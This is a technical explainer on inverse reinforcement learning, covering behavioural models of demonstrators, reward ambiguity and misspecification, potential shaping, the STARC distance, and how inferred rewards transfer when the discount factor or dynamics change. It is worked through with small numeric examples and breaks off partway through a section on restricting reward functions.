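# When ambiguity in a learned reward is harmless, and when a wrong model of the demonstrator is not

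## How a reward is inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to everything that can happen, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the behaviour is given, such as a recording of somebody driving, and the reward function is unknown. Ng and Russell first stated the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wanted to let a machine acquire a skill from an expert and to find out what a natural system is optimising.

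Inferring a reward from behaviour is useful because people can often do a task well without being able to write down what doing it well involves. Skalse and Abate (2023) observe in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that it is very hard to write a reward function for grasping an object safely or speaking politely that no algorithm could maximise in some unintended way. Demonstrations, on the other hand, can be easy to collect. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of vehicle manufacturers, who can learn from the way their customers drive.

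### States, actions and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states (the situations an agent can be in) and a finite set of actions. At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a, and the transition function τ (also called the dynamics) gives the probability of each next state s′. A transition consists of a state, an action and the next state, and the reward function R assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each transition.

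Many papers let the reward depend only on the state and action. This loses no generality while the dynamics stay fixed, because replacing R(s, a, s′) with its average over the possible next states leaves the value of every policy unchanged. But Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the replacement holds for only one transition function, so the reward has to depend on the next state as well if we want to study what happens under other dynamics.

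A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a course of events is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its weight with each step of delay. An agent that acts perfectly follows a policy with the highest expected return.

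The most useful quantity for what follows is the optimal Q-function. Q⋆(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible ever after. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q⋆(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ · max over a′ of Q⋆(s′, a′) ]

where E is the average over next states s′. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action in whatever state comes next. For a given reward function, transition function and discount factor, exactly one function satisfies the equation.

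In the first state of a two-state problem, the demonstrator (the person or agent whose behaviour the learner observes) can either take or wait. Taking gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Waiting gives 0 and leads to the second state, where the only action is to collect, which gives 2 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, Q⋆ is 1 for taking and 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for waiting, so waiting is better by 0.8.

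### Three models of the demonstrator

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour. A demonstrator who waits may want a larger payment, or may not have noticed that there was anything to take. This assumption is called a behavioural model. Formally, it is a function that maps each reward function to a policy. Given a policy, inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that the model maps to that policy. Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms use one of three behavioural models.

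The oldest model of the demonstrator is the optimality model, which Ng and Russell used. Under it, the demonstrator takes only the best actions, so π(a | s) is above zero only where a maximises Q⋆(s, a). In the two-state problem, such a demonstrator waits every time. The model does not allow for mistakes, so if a person waits ninety-nine times and takes once, the only possible explanation is that taking and waiting are exactly equally good.

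Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a method that would not require an infallible expert. They made the probability of an action grow exponentially with its optimal long-run value, which is what the field now calls the Boltzmann-rational model:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q⋆(s, a)) / (sum over a′ of exp(β Q⋆(s, a′)))

The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better actions. (Skalse and Abate call β the temperature, but Ramachandran and Amir use that word for its inverse.) With two actions, the probability of choosing each depends only on β and the gap between their values. In the example the gap is 0.8, so at β = 1 the demonstrator waits with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), which is 0.69. At β = 5 the probability is 0.98, and as β falls towards zero it approaches 0.5.

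The third is the maximal causal entropy model, which Ziebart introduced. Here the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness in its choices:

E[ sum over t of γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ)) ) ]

H is the entropy of the choice in a state: zero when the demonstrator is certain to take one action, largest when all actions are equally likely. The weight α sets the size of the bonus. The policy that maximises this sum has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann-rational one, with 1/α in the place of β, but it uses a "soft" Q-function instead of Q⋆:

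Qsoft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ α log( sum over a′ of exp(Qsoft(s′, a′) / α) ) ]

It differs from the Bellman equation above only in replacing the best next action with a smoothed sum over next actions. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator values each action as though its later choices will be perfect, although they won't be, whereas a demonstrator on the maximal causal entropy model allows for its own later randomness and counts the bonus for it. In the two-state problem the second state offers no choice, so both models give a 0.69 probability of waiting (with α = 1). The models differ if the second state also offers the option of leaving with nothing. The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator still waits with probability 0.69, because the best continuation is unchanged. Under the maximal causal entropy model, the second state is now worth log(exp(2) + exp(0)), or about 2.13, and the probability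 of waiting rises to 0.71.

Gleave and Toyer give a practical reason for modelling people this way. The entropy bonus lets a learner treat poor actions as random mistakes, so no set of demonstrations is impossible under the model. Skalse and Abate add a psychological one. Someone with limited planning ability has reason to avoid strategies that are sensitive to mistakes, and the entropy bonus roughly captures this. For example, a traveller may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster journey with several changes, because a missed connection would spoil the faster one.

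Algorithms invert these models in different ways. Ramachandran and Amir start with a prior probability for every reward function, multiply it by the probability the model gives to each observed action, and end with a posterior distribution over reward functions. Methods based on maximal causal entropy usually look for a single reward function. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation, such as speed or distance from the kerb. As Gleave and Toyer describe it, the learner computes the policy that its current weights imply, compares the features that policy collects with those the demonstrator collected, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats until the two match. The choice of algorithm matters little for the rest of the argument, because Skalse and Abate's results concern the behavioural models themselves and apply to any algorithm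 that inverts one of them.

### Two ways to get the wrong reward

Suppose the learner has the right model, Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and has observed enough to know the demonstrator's probability of waiting exactly. From that probability, 0.69, it can infer only that waiting is worth 0.8 more than taking. The true rewards of 1 for taking, 0 for waiting and 2 for collecting fit this difference, but so do rewards of 10, 0 and 12, since 0.9 × 12 − 10 is also 0.8. Rewards of 1, 1.8 and 0 fit it too, although they describe a demonstrator who likes the waiting itself and does not care about the prize. Further observation in this environment cannot distinguish between these three sets of rewards.

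Several reward functions can fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data and a correct behavioural model. This is called ambiguity, or partial identifiability; Ng and Russell called it degeneracy. It is worse under the optimality model. If a demonstrator always waits, and the rewards for taking and waiting are set at 1 and 0, any reward for collecting above about 1.11 explains the behaviour. A reward of zero for everything also explains it, because every policy is then optimal. Rival explanations arise in ordinary cases too. Ramachandran and Amir give a problem with four states in which the expert's action in one state leads back to that state with probability 0.4 and to two others with probability 0.3 each. A high reward in any of these three states would explain the action. Their remedy, a distribution over rewards, represents the ambiguity without removing it. When two reward functions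 give the same policy, the data multiply the probability of both by the same amount, so their relative probability depends only on the prior.

Suppose the same data came from a different demonstrator, who waits 69% of the time out of habit, whatever the rewards, and would be better off taking. A learner that still assumes Boltzmann rationality again concludes that waiting is worth 0.8 more, which is false even though the model fits the data perfectly. This is called misspecification, which means that the behavioural model used for inference differs from the one that produced the data. When the model is correct, the true reward is always among the candidates, and the only difficulty is that other rewards also fit the data. A false model may exclude the true reward, and more data will then make the learner more confident in the wrong set.

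In this setting, a poor fit cannot reveal that the Boltzmann-rational model is false. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that gives every action some positive probability is the Boltzmann-rational policy of some reward function. A learner that is free to choose the reward can therefore explain habit, confusion or spite as well as it explains sensible choice.

Skalse and Abate put both problems into one line of notation. Let R\* be the true reward function, g the process that actually turns rewards into behaviour, and f the behavioural model that the learner assumes. With unlimited data the learner arrives at some reward function R′ for which

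f(R′) = g(R\*)

If f and g are the same function, the only possible problem is that several R′ satisfy the equation. If they differ, the model is misspecified. The transition function, the discount factor and β (or α) are all part of f, so a learner with the right formula but the wrong discount factor still has a misspecified model.

Outside very narrow domains, f will always differ from g. Skalse and Abate argue that a complete account of how human preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. The three standard models amount to optimal choice, with or without noise. Human demonstrations also differ observably from the artificial ones researchers generate from these models. The open question is therefore whether a mostly accurate behavioural model is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward.

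### What the learned reward is for

How much either problem matters depends on how the inferred reward will be used. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) turned this into a test for ambiguity. The ambiguity is harmless if every change to the reward function that would leave the data the same would also make no difference to the intended use. The same test works for other kinds of data, such as people's comparisons of two courses of action.

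Imitation is the least demanding use of an inferred reward. Someone who wants a machine to drive like a given driver doesn't need to know why the driver drives that way, and a false reward is good enough if it produces the right behaviour. The equation above even implies that the error from a false model can cancel out, because applying f to R′ gives the observed policy whether or not f is true. The learner that misread the habitual demonstrator would still wait 69% of the time if it acted on its own Boltzmann-rational model.

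The cancelling stops when the learner tries to do better than the demonstrator. To plan in the training environment, where the transition function and discount factor are the same as when it learned the reward, the learner computes the best policy for R′ and follows it. In the habitual case, it would now wait every time, which is always the worse choice. This kind of planning requires R′ to have the same optimal policies as R\*. In complex environments, where an algorithm seldom finds an optimal policy, Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter standard that the two reward functions have the same policy order, which is the ranking of all policies by expected discounted reward.

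People who favour learning a reward over copying a policy usually want to use the reward to plan in other environments. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's description of the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Ramachandran and Amir likewise argue that an agent that knows the reward can compute a new policy when the environment changes. But ambiguity that was harmless in the training environment can matter when the reward is used this way. The rewards 1, 0, 2 and 1, 1.8, 0 recommend the same action only while the discount factor stays above 0.5. Below that, the prize of 2 is worth less than 1 by the time it arrives, so a planner will take under the first set of rewards but still wait under the second, which rewards waiting immediately.

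The last use is to infer what someone wants, as a biologist might with an animal or a machine with the person it serves. Skalse and Abate mainly have this use in mind, but their measure suits it least well. The measure compares rewards by how they rank policies in the training environment, so it treats the demonstrator who wants the prize and the one who likes to wait as the same. Skalse and Abate call ambiguity unproblematic if it leads to no wrong decision in that environment, but a person could meet that condition and still be quite mistaken about someone's motives.

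Skalse and Abate's theorems show that, for all three standard models, ambiguity is harmless as long as the reward is used only in the environment where it was learned, while even a mild error in the assumed discount factor or transition function can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. These results concern what can be guaranteed with unlimited data, and a guarantee can fail because of rare cases. The theorems alone cannot settle whether the same holds for ordinary errors, actual demonstrators and rewards that somebody goes on to use.

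## Why ambiguity is harmless in the training environment

A learner that only has to choose between taking and waiting in the two-state problem doesn't need to know whether the demonstrator wants the prize or enjoys the waiting, because waiting is worth 0.8 more under every reward function that fits the data. To put this in symbols, let f be the function that produces the observed data from a reward function, and let g now be the function that produces whatever the learner wants to compute, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity passes the test of Skalse and colleagues if, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂,

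f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Ambiguity in a learned reward is always harmless when the data alone determine the answer. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes the best action in each state more often than any worse one, so anyone who knows its policy can find an optimal policy by picking the most frequent action in every state. Less obviously, noisy behaviour also determines how any two policies compare, including two bad ones. To prove this, we have to find every change to a reward function that leaves the behaviour the same, and for both of the noisy models there are only two kinds.

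### Potential shaping

Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for each transition the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping. The potentials can be any numbers, except that the potential must be zero once the episode has ended. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 and proved that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any transition function.

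To see why, add up what the potentials contribute to the return of one course of events:

[γ Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ [γ Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ² [γ Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γ Φ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γ Φ(s₁) from the second, the γ² Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. After n steps, only γⁿ Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. Because γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γⁿ Φ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows. The return therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so every policy's average return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

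If the second state in the two-state problem has a potential of 100 and the first has zero, the reward for taking is still 1. The reward for waiting becomes 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90, and the reward for collecting becomes 2 − 100 = −98. The total discounted reward from waiting and then collecting is still 90 + 0.9 × (−98) = 1.8.

Each rival explanation that fitted the demonstrator's behaviour in this problem comes from a different choice of potentials. A potential of 2 on the second state gives rewards of 1, 1.8 and 0, which describe the demonstrator who likes waiting for its own sake. Potentials of −9 on the first state and −10 on the second give 10, 0 and 12. The potential on the first state raises the values of taking and waiting by 9 each, to 10 and 10.8, so the difference between them is still 0.8.

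The size of a change to the reward is a poor guide to whether it is harmless. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the demonstrator's best choice, while a potential of 100 does not. The subtraction leaves 0 for taking, −1 for waiting and 1 for collecting, so waiting is worth −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1 and the demonstrator ought to take. This happens because waiting leads to two rewards and taking to only one, so the subtraction applies twice to waiting. In a task that never ends, every policy receives endlessly many rewards, so subtracting a constant lowers the value of every policy equally. The subtraction is then a case of potential shaping, with the same potential in every state (10, if the constant is 1 and γ is 0.9).

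### Next-state redistribution

An agent chooses its action but not always what comes of it. Next-state redistribution, which the papers write as S′-redistribution, changes the rewards for the possible next states of an action while keeping their average the same:

E[ R₂(s, a, s′) ] = E[ R₁(s, a, s′) ] for every state s and action a

Suppose waiting leads to the second state with probability 0.8 and ends the episode with probability 0.2. One demonstrator doesn't care about the moment of finding out which happens, and has a reward of 0 for either outcome. Another has a reward of 1 for reaching the second state and −4 for missing it. The average reward is 0 for both, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. Only the average enters the Bellman equation, so both demonstrators have the same Q⋆ and behave alike.

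Transitions that never happen don't affect the average, so their rewards can be anything. For example, if taking the money always ends the episode, a reward of a million for taking it and landing in the second state would have no effect on the data.

Redistribution is possible only because the reward may depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues point out that if the reward depends only on the state and action, redistribution disappears, and so do the potential shapings that would make the reward depend on the next state. The Q-function then determines the reward uniquely. But a researcher who restricts the reward this way, perhaps just to simplify the notation, assumes something about what the demonstrator cares about that may be false.

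A similar ambiguity arises when the payments themselves are random. A certain payment of 2 and a coin toss between 0 and 4 have the same average, so a demonstrator who maximises expected return treats them alike. The difference doesn't matter to a planner that also maximises expected return, but it can matter to one that is supposed to avoid risk.

### What the behaviour of a noisy demonstrator fixes

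Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions have the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and next-state redistribution. They prove that the same is true for maximal causal entropy policies. Ng and Russell had earlier covered the special case of optimal policies with rewards that depend only on the state. In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch covered maximal causal entropy policies with rewards that depend on the state and action.

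The proof for the Boltzmann-rational model works backwards from the policy to the reward. If two actions in the same state differ in value by some gap, the ratio of their probabilities is exp(β × gap). Given β, a learner can recover the gap by taking the logarithm of this ratio and dividing by β. In the two-state problem, the demonstrator waits 69% of the time and takes 31% of the time, so β × gap is the logarithm of 0.69/0.31, or about 0.8.

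The gaps leave one number per state undetermined, the overall level of the values in that state. For example, raising the values of taking and waiting by 9 each changes neither probability. Potential shaping also shifts all the values in a state equally, lowering each value in state s by Φ(s). So if two reward functions have the same gaps, some set of potentials turns the Q-function of one into the Q-function of the other.

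Once the Q-functions agree, we can rearrange the Bellman equation:

E[ R(s, a, s′) ] = Q⋆(s, a) − γ E[ max over a′ of Q⋆(s′, a′) ]

The right-hand side contains only Q⋆, so Q⋆ determines the average reward of every action in every state. Any remaining difference between the two reward functions must be a redistribution. The same argument works for the maximal causal entropy model with the soft Q-function, because adding a constant to all the values in a state adds that constant to their smoothed sum.

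Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. The original two-state problem has three rewards to infer, and the policy gives only one equation: the reward for waiting, plus 0.9 times the reward for collecting, minus the reward for taking, is 0.8. That leaves two free numbers, one for the potential of each state. Problems with more states leave more numbers free, and each can be as large as we like, so there are always infinitely many candidate reward functions.

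Whether such a large set is harmless depends on which reward functions give the same policy order. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same way exactly when they differ by potential shaping, next-state redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. This is because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weight on each transition is the expected discounted number of times the policy passes through it. Two such sums order all policies alike only if one is a positive multiple of the other, apart from the parts added by shaping and redistribution, which contribute the same amount to every policy.

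The behaviour of a noisy demonstrator therefore determines the policy order and, when β is known, the scale of the reward. The table lists the kinds of knowledge from most to least informative, and what each leaves undetermined.

| What the learner knows | Changes to the reward function that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| The optimal Q-function | Next-state redistribution |
| The Boltzmann-rational or maximal causal entropy policy | Next-state redistribution, potential shaping |
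| The policy order | Next-state redistribution, potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant |
| The set of optimal policies | Any change after which the same actions are best in every state |

A learner can compute the lower objects in this table from the higher ones, but never the reverse. If an object is too ambiguous for some purpose, so is anything computed from it. Any other behavioural model that derives behaviour from the Q-function therefore has at least the ambiguity in the first row. It may have much more, so the good result for the two noisy models doesn't automatically carry over to others.

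### What the behaviour of a perfect demonstrator leaves open

Under the optimality model the learner only sees which actions are best. Skalse and colleagues describe the rewards that fit as follows. Choose any number ψ(s) for each state, to serve as the value of being there. Then choose rewards for which

E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γ ψ(s′) ] = ψ(s) for the best actions, and < ψ(s) for all others

The other actions can fall any distance below ψ(s). A perfect demonstrator would avoid an action whether it was slightly worse than the best one or catastrophic.

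An agent in a single state repeatedly chooses among three actions. One reward function gives 1, 0.9 and 0 for the three actions, and another gives 1, 0 and 0.9. A perfect demonstrator always takes the first action under both. If the learner does too, it doesn't matter which reward function is the true one. But suppose the first is true, the learner has inferred the second, and its policy is slightly suboptimal, taking the first action nine times in ten and the second action otherwise. By the inferred reward, this policy averages 0.9 per step. Always taking the third action also gets 0.9 per step, so switching to it would lose nothing by that reward. By the true reward, the switch lowers the average from 0.99 per step to 0.

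Skalse and Abate show that a perfect demonstrator's policy generally doesn't determine how the reward ranks all policies, unless the environment has only one state and two actions. It does for some reward functions. For example, if there is one state and three actions, and the demonstrator uses the first two actions but never the third, then the first two are equally good and the third is worse, which is enough to rank every policy. Where the ranking remains ambiguous, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the learner will find an optimal policy, but harmful if it may end up with a suboptimal one.

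In that example the learner infers that an action is worse because the demonstrator never takes it, which is only sound if the demonstrator uses every action that is tied for best. Without this assumption, a demonstrator who always takes the first action may have settled on it out of several equally good ones. The zero reward then fits any behaviour, as Ng and Russell noted, so the data no longer determine even the set of optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues admit that the assumption may be demanding, but they think that making it when it is false does little harm if the learner only needs an optimal policy. The learner may wrongly rule out an equally good action, but it will never treat an inferior action as optimal.

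A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator is more informative than one who makes no mistakes, because how often it makes each mistake depends on how much reward the mistake loses. In the three-action problem with β = 1, it takes the actions with probabilities of 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16 under the first reward function, and 0.44, 0.16 and 0.40 under the second. The learner can tell the two reward functions apart by which mistake is more common. Noise that doesn't depend on the reward doesn't help. A demonstrator who takes the best action nine times out of ten and otherwise picks at random would take the second and third actions equally often under both reward functions, so the learner would learn no more than from a perfect demonstrator.

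### A distance between reward functions

So far we have only asked whether two reward functions rank policies in the same order. To measure how wrong an inferred reward is, we need a distance between reward functions, and Euclidean distance is misleading. In the three-action problem, rewards of (1, 0, 0) and (101, 100, 100) are 173 apart, although they rank all policies identically. Rewards of (0.01, 0, 0) and (−0.01, 0, 0) are only 0.02 apart, and they rank all policies in opposite orders.

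*STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison, 2023) proposed a family of distances between reward functions that avoid this problem. These distances remove every difference that does not affect how the rewards rank policies, then measure what is left.

The calculation starts by replacing each reward function with a standard representative of all those that differ from it by potential shaping and next-state redistribution. Skalse and Abate usually pick the representative with the smallest Euclidean length. Another option is to pick any fixed policy π, write V(s) for its expected return from state s, and compute

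C(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γ V(s′) ]

This version is practical in large environments because established methods exist for estimating V. In the three-action problem, where the only state repeats forever, the first option amounts to subtracting the average of the three rewards, and the second does the same if π takes all three actions equally often. So (1, 0, 0) and (101, 100, 100) both become (0.67, −0.33, −0.33), while (0.01, 0, 0) becomes (0.0067, −0.0033, −0.0033).

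Next, we divide each representative by its length to remove differences of scale. All three reward functions are now (0.82, −0.41, −0.41), and (−0.01, 0, 0) has become (−0.82, 0.41, 0.41). A representative that is zero everywhere, which means that all policies are equally good, stays as it is. Finally, we measure the Euclidean distance between the results and halve it so that it lies between 0 and 1. The pair that was 173 apart now has a STARC distance of 0, and the pair that was 0.02 apart has a distance of 1.

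What makes this distance useful is its connection to regret, the reward lost by following one policy in place of a better one. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under R₁. Suppose a learner moves from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because π₂ is at least as good according to R₂. Skalse and Abate prove that the loss under R₁ is limited:

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

Here d is the STARC distance, the bracket is the difference between the best and worst possible returns under R₁, and U is a constant. They also prove a lower bound. For any two reward functions, some pair of policies gives a loss of at least L times the same product, where L is another constant. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, and any other distance with these two properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. Earlier proposals didn't achieve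 this. According to Skalse and Abate, the EPIC distance of Gleave and colleagues has an upper bound on regret but a weaker guarantee overall, and Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a regret bound for their DARD distance.

For example, suppose the true rewards in the three-action problem are (1, 0, 0) and the learner has inferred (1, 0.5, 0). The STARC distance between them is 0.26. Under the inferred reward, always taking the second action is as good as a mixture that picks the first or third with equal probability. Under the true reward, the second action earns 0 per step and the mixture earns 0.5, so a learner that chooses the second action over the mixture loses half the full range. This is the worst case for this pair of rewards. But a learner that fully optimises the inferred reward will take the first action every time and lose nothing.

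The distance is stricter than many uses require, because it covers every pair of policies that a learner might compare. For example, the reward functions (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9) have the same optimal policy but are 0.82 apart. U depends on the environment, and since no loss can exceed the full range, the upper bound is informative only when U times the distance is below 1. A distance of zero always meets this condition, and for the two noisy models, any two reward functions that fit the data are at a distance of zero.

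### How much the result depends on its conditions

Skalse and Abate conclude that the ambiguity of the two noisy models is harmless, which they call good news despite the caveats. The mathematics supports that conclusion in the setting they define. How far it holds in practice depends on several conditions, some harder to meet than others.

The proof relies heavily on the behavioural model being correct, and no simple model of human beings is correct. The learner can tell a slightly worse action from a terrible one only because it assumes an exact formula relating how bad a mistake is to how often a person makes it. If a person often presses the second button because it is next to the first, the learner will infer that the second button is nearly as good.

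The data also have to be unlimited, but in practice the learner estimates the demonstrator's probabilities from a finite number of decisions. If 69 of 100 observed decisions in the two-state problem are waits, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 0.4 to 1.2, which is enough to conclude that waiting is better. If seven of ten are waits, the interval includes zero, so the data are not enough to conclude that.

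The more competent the demonstrator, the harder the gap is to measure. At β = 20, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator in the two-state problem takes instead of waiting about once in nine million decisions, so any realistic record will contain only waits. The learner can infer from such a record that waiting is better, but it can't put an upper limit on how much better. In theory, the noisy demonstrator's policy still determines the whole policy order, but the record gives the learner little more information than a perfect demonstrator's would. The ambiguity left by a perfect demonstrator is harmless only to a planner that finds the optimum.

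The theorems about policies assume that the learner knows what the demonstrator would do in every state, but a recording shows only the states the demonstrator visited. For the two noisy models, Skalse and colleagues show that this makes almost no difference with unlimited data. These demonstrators sometimes take every action, so they eventually visit every state that can be reached from the start. The only additional ambiguity concerns transitions out of unreachable states. However, some reachable states may take a very long time to appear in the data. At β = 5, the demonstrator might make a given mistake with a probability of about 0.018. A state that lies behind five such mistakes would appear about once in 500 million attempts.

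A perfect demonstrator never visits such states, however long the recording. Suppose taking is the better choice, so the demonstrator never enters the second state, and that state contains two buttons. The recording can't show which button is better. The inferred rewards in that state, together with the reward for waiting, must keep waiting less attractive than taking, but either button could still be the better one. A learner that starts in the first state and makes no mistakes doesn't need to know which, but one that enters the second state by accident can't tell which button to press.

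The last condition on the learner itself is how well it optimises. The noisy models have an advantage here because, under them, the demonstrator's behaviour determines the ranking of all policies. If that ranking is right, any change that improves a policy under the inferred reward also improves it under the true reward.

But two reward functions can have the same policy order and still be very different to optimise. If the second state of the two-state problem has a potential of −100 instead of +100, waiting gives an immediate reward of −90 and collecting gives 102. The total value of waiting is still −90 + 0.9 × 102 = 1.8. An algorithm that looks only one step ahead would choose based on the potential rather than on what the demonstrator wants. It would wait when the potential is +100, because the immediate reward is 90, and take when it is −100.

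The shaping terms telescope, so after n steps they have added γⁿ Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The ranking of policies is sure to be preserved only once the first term is negligible. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 100, that term takes 44 steps to fall below 1. The data don't limit the size of the potentials, so a planner with a limited horizon isn't guaranteed to do well with whichever reward function the learner settles on.

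Finally, the learner has to use the inferred reward in the same environment where it was inferred. Potential shaping depends on that environment's discount factor, and next-state redistribution preserves average rewards only under that environment's transition function. If the discount factor or the transition function changes, the cancellations that made the ambiguity harmless are no longer exact.

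## What the ambiguity costs when the discount or the dynamics change

In the two-state problem, the original rewards (1 for taking, 0 for waiting and 2 for collecting) and the shaped rewards (1, 90 and −98) produce the same behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9, because waiting is worth 1.8 under both. Suppose a learner infers the shaped rewards and then plans with them at a discount factor of 0.91. Under the original rewards, waiting is now worth 0.91 × 2 = 1.82 and is still the better choice. Under the shaped rewards it is worth 90 − 0.91 × 98 = 0.82, less than the 1 for taking, so the learner will take.

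At a discount factor of 0.91, the 100 that the shaping subtracts from the later reward counts as 91 instead of 90, so the value of waiting falls by 1. More generally, a potential of X on the second state changes the value of waiting by (0.9 − γ) × X. If the discount factor falls below 0.9 instead, a negative potential lowers the value of waiting in the same way.

A change in the dynamics causes similar reversals through next-state redistribution. Suppose an agent chooses between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. One reward function gives 1 for either outcome, and another gives 101 for the first and −99 for the second. The gamble is worth 1 on average under both, so they predict the same behaviour. If the probability of the first outcome falls to 0.49, the gamble is still worth 1 under the first reward function. Under the second it is worth 0.49 × 101 − 0.51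 × 99 = −1, so the agent should choose the safe option.

Skalse and Abate give an example in which two reward functions fit the same behaviour but favour opposite behaviour once the dynamics change. An agent moves around a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any move to the right and −1 for any move to the left. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Trying to go right is worth 1 under both, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. If the floor is no longer slippery, the agent always moves in the direction it tries to go, and its best action under the second reward function is to go left.

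Potential shaping causes trouble only when the discount factor changes, and next-state redistribution only when the dynamics change.

### How wrong the reward can be after a small change

Skalse and Abate's theorems on transfer apply to any behavioural model that gives the same policy for rewards that differ by next-state redistribution, as all three standard models do. Suppose the new dynamics differ from the old for at least one action in one state. Then there are two reward functions that fit the same data but have different optimal policies under the new dynamics. A stronger result is that, for every possible set of data, the reward functions that fit include pairs whose STARC distance under the new dynamics is arbitrarily close to 1, the maximum.

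They prove the same two results for potential shaping and any change in the discount factor, provided that the agent's action affects the next state in at least one state. Without that condition, the agent never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, so the discount factor can't affect which policy is best.

A tiny change in the environment can do as much damage as a large one. The shaped rewards equal the original rewards plus 100 copies of another reward function, which gives 0 for taking, 0.9 for waiting and −1 for collecting. In the training environment this extra reward function is worth exactly zero whatever the agent does, so the data are compatible with any number of copies. At a discount factor of 0.91, each copy lowers the value of waiting by 0.01, and 100 copies are enough to reverse the choice. At 0.901, each copy lowers it by only 0.001, so the reversal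 takes just over 802 copies, which fit the data equally well.

The argument for dynamics is similar. The two rewards in the gamble must average 1 at the old odds, and we want them to average something else, such as −1, at the new odds. These two equations in two unknowns always have a solution when the odds differ. Even if the probability of the first outcome falls only from 0.5 to 0.499, rewards of 1001 and −999 satisfy both equations. When the dynamics change for a single action, only that action's average reward becomes undetermined. This doesn't affect comparisons between policies that never use the action, but the action's average reward can be large enough to outweigh all other rewards.

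The STARC distance reaches its maximum because it ignores scale. When a large enough multiple of the extra reward function is added, the original reward hardly affects the ranking of policies. Adding a large positive multiple therefore ranks policies in nearly the opposite order to adding a large negative one. The true reward need not be near either extreme, but because the extremes are nearly opposite, it must be at a distance of about 0.7 or more from at least one of them.

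The theorems don't show that a learner will choose such an extreme reward. Suppose every reward in the two-state problem is between -10 and 10. The reward for collecting is 2 minus the potential of the second state, so that potential can be at most 12. Moving the discount factor to 0.91 can then lower the value of waiting by at most 0.12, which is too little to reverse the choice. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) assumes bounded rewards and shows that, under certain conditions, a reward learned from one demonstrator transfers to nearby dynamics. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorems, which put no bound on the rewards.

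But a bound offers little protection against larger changes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, observe that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume a demonstrator who looks only at immediate rewards. In the two-state problem, such a method would infer rewards of 1, 1.8 and 0, as if the demonstrator liked waiting for its own sake. None of these rewards is extreme. Suppose that waiting now leads to the prize only half the time and otherwise ends the episode. Under the true rewards, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.9, so the agent should take. The learned reward for waiting is still 1.8 whatever it leads to, so the learner will keep waiting.

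### Restricting what the reward can depend on

Ruling out some candidate rewards in advance can make the learned reward more transferable. If the reward can depend only on the state and action, next-state redistribution is impossible. This restriction solves the problem with the gamble, but it isn't enough in general.

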